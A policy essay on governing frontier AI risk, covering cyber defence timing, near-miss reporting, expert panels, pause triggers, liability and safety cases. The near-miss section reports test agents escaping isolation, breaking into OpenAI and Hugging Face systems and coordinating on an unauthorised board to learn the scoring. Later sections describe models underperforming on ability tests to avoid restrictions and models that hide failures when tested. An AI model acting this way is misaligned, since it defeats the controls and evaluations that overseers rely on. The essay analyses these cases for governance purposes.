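Cybersecurity is the most urgent case. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers can widely use the same abilities. How much defenders gain depends on how fast they work. Suppose a software supplier gets a model six months before criminals have an equally good one. If the supplier takes two months to repair a flaw and hospitals take three months to install the repair, hospitals will be protected in time only from flaws found in the first month.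 If they can install it in one month, they will be protected from flaws found in the first three. Paying for more hospital technicians might therefore protect more patients than a better model would.

An official can approve this kind of spending without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. Checking whether a hospital has installed a fix also doesn't require an AI company's internal data.

OpenAI sells AI, so it benefits from a plan that gives defenders more AI. A tool that finds software flaws for a hospital can also find them for a criminal. Ventilation and software repairs also do little to reduce the chance that people lose control of a highly capable system. According to the essay, it is unclear whether anyone can fully solve that problem. Policymakers might also treat these defences as a substitute for rules on the models themselves, much as a power company might fit a filter to a coal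 plant and go on emitting carbon dioxide.

### Learning from near misses

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had lowered some safeguards to reveal their full ability. The agents got past the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI said nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. METR, which investigated in August, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

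A reactor regulator could use the failure records of pumps and generators to estimate how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail too. Nobody has comparable records for AI agents. With two more safeguards between the break-in and a disaster, each failing one time in ten, the chance of disaster would be 1 in 100 if they failed independently, but 1 in 10 if they always failed together. Shared failures are a particular problem with AI because agents that run on the same model share its flaws, much as two diesel generators can share bad fuel. The 700 agents that joined the attack are therefore closer to one failure than to 700 separate ones.

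Engineers can learn from the incident without a numerical estimate. It showed that isolation can fail and that agents can coordinate in ways their developer did not intend. In August, OpenAI announced new monitoring that adds about 20% to its computing costs during development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By November, its frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*). The incident may not be the only reason for these changes, since OpenAI had told reporters that the August safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident.

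The lessons also have to reach other companies. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. The United States then set up a confidential reporting system and had NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, run it. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

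*From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) proposes a similar database of near misses for AI, with shared categories for their causes. A 2025 article in Just Security calls for a central federal reporting system and argues that companies would benefit, because one large accident could turn the public against AI. The article cites an analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. The figure probably overstates the accident's effect, since American utilities had begun cancelling reactors before the 1979 accident, partly because of rising costs.

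Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their models reached real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. But much of the reporting is still voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, usually within 15 days. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework for complying with the Act and with the EU's code of practice. The Act counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury, though another clause covers some models that deceive their developers. A break-in during a test that injures nobody may therefore not count, even though reactor operators have to report near misses of this kind.

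One objection to this approach is that fixes for today's systems will not work on a superintelligent one. Kasirzadeh replies that strict aircraft inspections also grew out of decades of learning from failures. But aviation could survive each crash and had time to improve. Near misses are therefore a better guide to next year's agents than to a system far more capable than its makers.

### Standing expert assessment

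Two international efforts now review the evidence on AI. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, draws on more than 100 experts and on advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. According to the United Nations (2026), the 40-member scientific panel that the UN General Assembly created in 2025 published a preliminary report in July 2026 and will publish its first full report in 2027.

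Two 2026 reports on AI describe the worst outcomes in words instead of probabilities. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call loss of control a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". They report that some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) writes that the gap between AI's abilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In the press release, the panel's co-chair Maria Ressa called the risks to societies, security and "our species" too high.

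This wording avoids the false reassurance of the IPCC's "low likelihood" label, but "may" could mean 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, so a finance minister cannot use it to divide a budget. More practically, Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that would all have to hold for people to lose control: an AI system has the necessary abilities, it tends to use them harmfully, and its setting gives it the opportunity. Officials can limit the opportunity, for example by keeping an agent away from the controls of a power grid, even if experts never agree on its tendencies.

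The two bodies also divide the work on chronic harms and tail risks. The 2026 safety report dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, and referred readers to other assessments, including the UN panel's. The panel covers both kinds, including deepfake abuse, deaths linked to chatbots and loss of control. Its summary lists these harms together but does not weigh them against each other.

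AI changes much faster than the climate. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, tasks become 3 to 8 times as long between yearly reports. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could not yet work alone for as long as a loss of control would require. That may have been correct, but after the Hugging Face break-in five months later, it no longer fully described what agents could do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had recommended special reports on urgent topics and regular reports every six months, which would cut the growth between reports to about 2 or 3 times. The panel plans to publish shorter briefs as AI develops.

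*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposes that NeurIPS, an AI research conference that drew over 16,000 people in 2024, take on part of the IPCC's role. It credits the IPCC's success to wide nominations, long discussion instead of votes, standard wording for uncertainty, and scientists' power to veto governments' edits. NeurIPS could test the idea with a year-round working group, a category for papers that try to settle disagreements, and debates with surveys before and after. NeurIPS would start with technical questions, such as which tests of AI models are reliable.

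Some AI researchers think a scientific conference such as NeurIPS should stay out of policy, or that the field is too divided to agree. Bommasani answers that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first, and that people who disagree about present and future risks can still agree on the need for better measurements. Industry influence is a stronger objection, because NeurIPS depends heavily on AI companies for money and many of their staff attend. Bommasani also concedes that seeking consensus tends to favour quantified outcomes and play down extreme ones, and AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. The UN panel's rule is better suited to these risks. Its members broadly agree on the report, but no one has to endorse every point, so a few doubters cannot keep a severe outcome out of it.

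Political support is also less certain than it was. At the 2023 AI summit, US vice-president Kamala Harris spoke of addressing every kind of AI risk, including threats to humanity. At the 2025 summit, her successor, J.D. Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. But the expert bodies can continue without one government's support. Their lack of access to company data limits them more, since they can review only what developers and outside researchers publish.

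### Triggers agreed in advance

London's flood planners can promise to start work at a given sea level because anyone can measure the sea, and the agency that reads the gauge gains nothing by ignoring it. AI companies have written similar rules for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development if a model reached a "Critical" level of risk. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains, a model at that level can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In August 2026 OpenAI decided that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached this level, and announced a two-week pause in some of its work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

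A trigger also has to leave enough time to respond. Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can complete 100-hour tasks, and safeguards take six months to build. If task length doubles every seven months, the company has to start building them when its models can complete 55-hour tasks. If it doubles every four months, the company has to start at 35 hours. Faster progress requires an earlier trigger, as faster sea-level rise does on the Thames.

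Unlike sea levels, AI models can also react to being measured in ways that distort the result. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

The greatest weakness of a company's own pause rule is that the company can change it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Center for AI Safety cited that decision in November, when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". OpenAI followed its own rule in August but said the same week that it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

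Anthropic answered in August that a company with good enough safeguards has no need to pause. It pointed to its 186-page risk report, The Next Web reports. In November it did delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic made that choice at the time, and a company under more pressure could choose differently.

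Companies have a reason not to bind themselves alone, because a company that stops can lose ground to rivals. OpenAI has therefore proposed common thresholds, at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. But it left open where the first threshold should be and how a company would pass, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI also supports mandatory national rules based on what models can do. A law would stop a company from dropping a threshold it had set for itself, though legislators would still have to choose what to measure. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used computing power, and required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Bommasani notes that researchers disagree about that choice, because computing power is easy to measure but may be a poor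 guide to risk.

### Compensation without proof of cause, and pooled insurance

The 1990 American compensation law for radiation victims worked, to the extent it did, because Congress could list the places, dates and diseases that qualified. Few of AI's harms can be listed this way. AI's documented harms, according to the UN panel, include deaths linked to chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week. At the world's average suicide rate of about nine per 100,000 a year, roughly 90,000 of a billion people would die by suicide each year even without chatbots. If chatbots raised the risk by 1%, they would cause 900 more deaths a year. A scheme that paid for every user's suicide would pay 100 other families for each one that AI had harmed. Among the most heavily exposed uranium miners, by contrast, radiation had caused most of the lung cancers.

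A narrower presumption could work better, such as one that applied only if a chatbot had encouraged someone to harm themselves. The agencies that tested nuclear weapons often failed to measure people's doses, but an AI company may have a full record of the conversation. Victims' families suing the company would need a right to see that record.

The EU has partly adopted this approach. Its revised *Product Liability Directive* (2024) covers AI software and medically recognised psychological harm, and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a claimant shows that a product was probably defective or probably caused the harm, the court must presume the defect or the causal link, though the company can try to disprove it. This is weaker than the American presumption for radiation victims because the claimant still has to show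 that the claim is likely.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI takes the opposite approach, because it depends on fault. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state sued on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The downwinders lost because of an exemption for policy decisions, but that exemption protects only the federal government, so OpenAI can't use it. A trial could also make internal documents public. But if companies learn that disclosing a near miss leads to a lawsuit, they may disclose less. Aviation solved this problem by limiting penalties for people who report honest mistakes, while still allowing punishment for crimes and deliberate violations.

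For larger disasters, Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes that AI developers should be liable up to a cap, whether or not they were at fault, and have to carry insurance. This follows the American system for reactor accidents and shares its main drawback, which is that victims or taxpayers would bear any loss above the cap. The reactor pool spreads a loss of up to $16 billion over more than 90 reactors. If five AI developers had to provide the same amount, each would owe $3.2 billion. Insurers may also be unwilling to sell the coverage. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

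*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, argues that courts should add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a company took an uninsurable risk. If an accident cost $10 million but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the court would add $100 million, the expected loss from the disaster that did not happen. This would make companies pay for tail risks in advance, because nobody could pay for the disaster itself. However, a judge would have to estimate the 1 in 1,000 probability, and an error of a factor of ten would change the penalty to $10 million or $1 billion.

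### Numerical risk targets and safety cases

Reactor regulators can set a limit on the risk of a meltdown because engineers can test pumps and generators and combine their failure rates. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler and colleagues, 2024) recommends that AI companies also define how much risk is too much, but use that limit mainly to decide which AI abilities should trigger precautions, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to govern decisions directly.

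A developer needs about 30,000 independent tries without a failure to be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 tries, and a computer can run them quickly. But the model may behave differently in tests. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it recognises tests and hides a tendency to fail once in 100 real uses. Its expected failure rate in real use is then at least 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000, however many tests it passes.

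Records of real use would help, but they go out of date when companies replace their models. If a company needs a year of use to observe enough rare failures and replaces its model every three months, it gets at most a quarter of the data it needs on each version. The company can add records from older versions only if the new model fails in the same ways, and the new model may fail differently.

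*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It does not need a single failure rate. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability adds complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release.

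Safety engineers have doubts about how AI researchers use safety cases. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and engineers there expect one to begin with the design and continue until the plant closes. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found that AI researchers mostly use them to argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests have found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, not merely because test planes do not crash. OpenAI's guidelines partly meet this criticism because they apply during training.

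Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case only confirms what everyone already believes. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the danger. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has objected to AI safety cases on similar grounds, and would prefer that developers simply collect evidence about the risks. Feakins and colleagues reply that a properly made safety case is a way of collecting that evidence.

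Someone outside the company therefore has to check the argument. In November, OpenAI let METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce begin assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). These assessors could find the kind of mistake that the Nimrod's engineers missed. Britain's nuclear regulator can also refuse to let a plant operate if its safety case is unconvincing, but only a government could give AI assessors that power.
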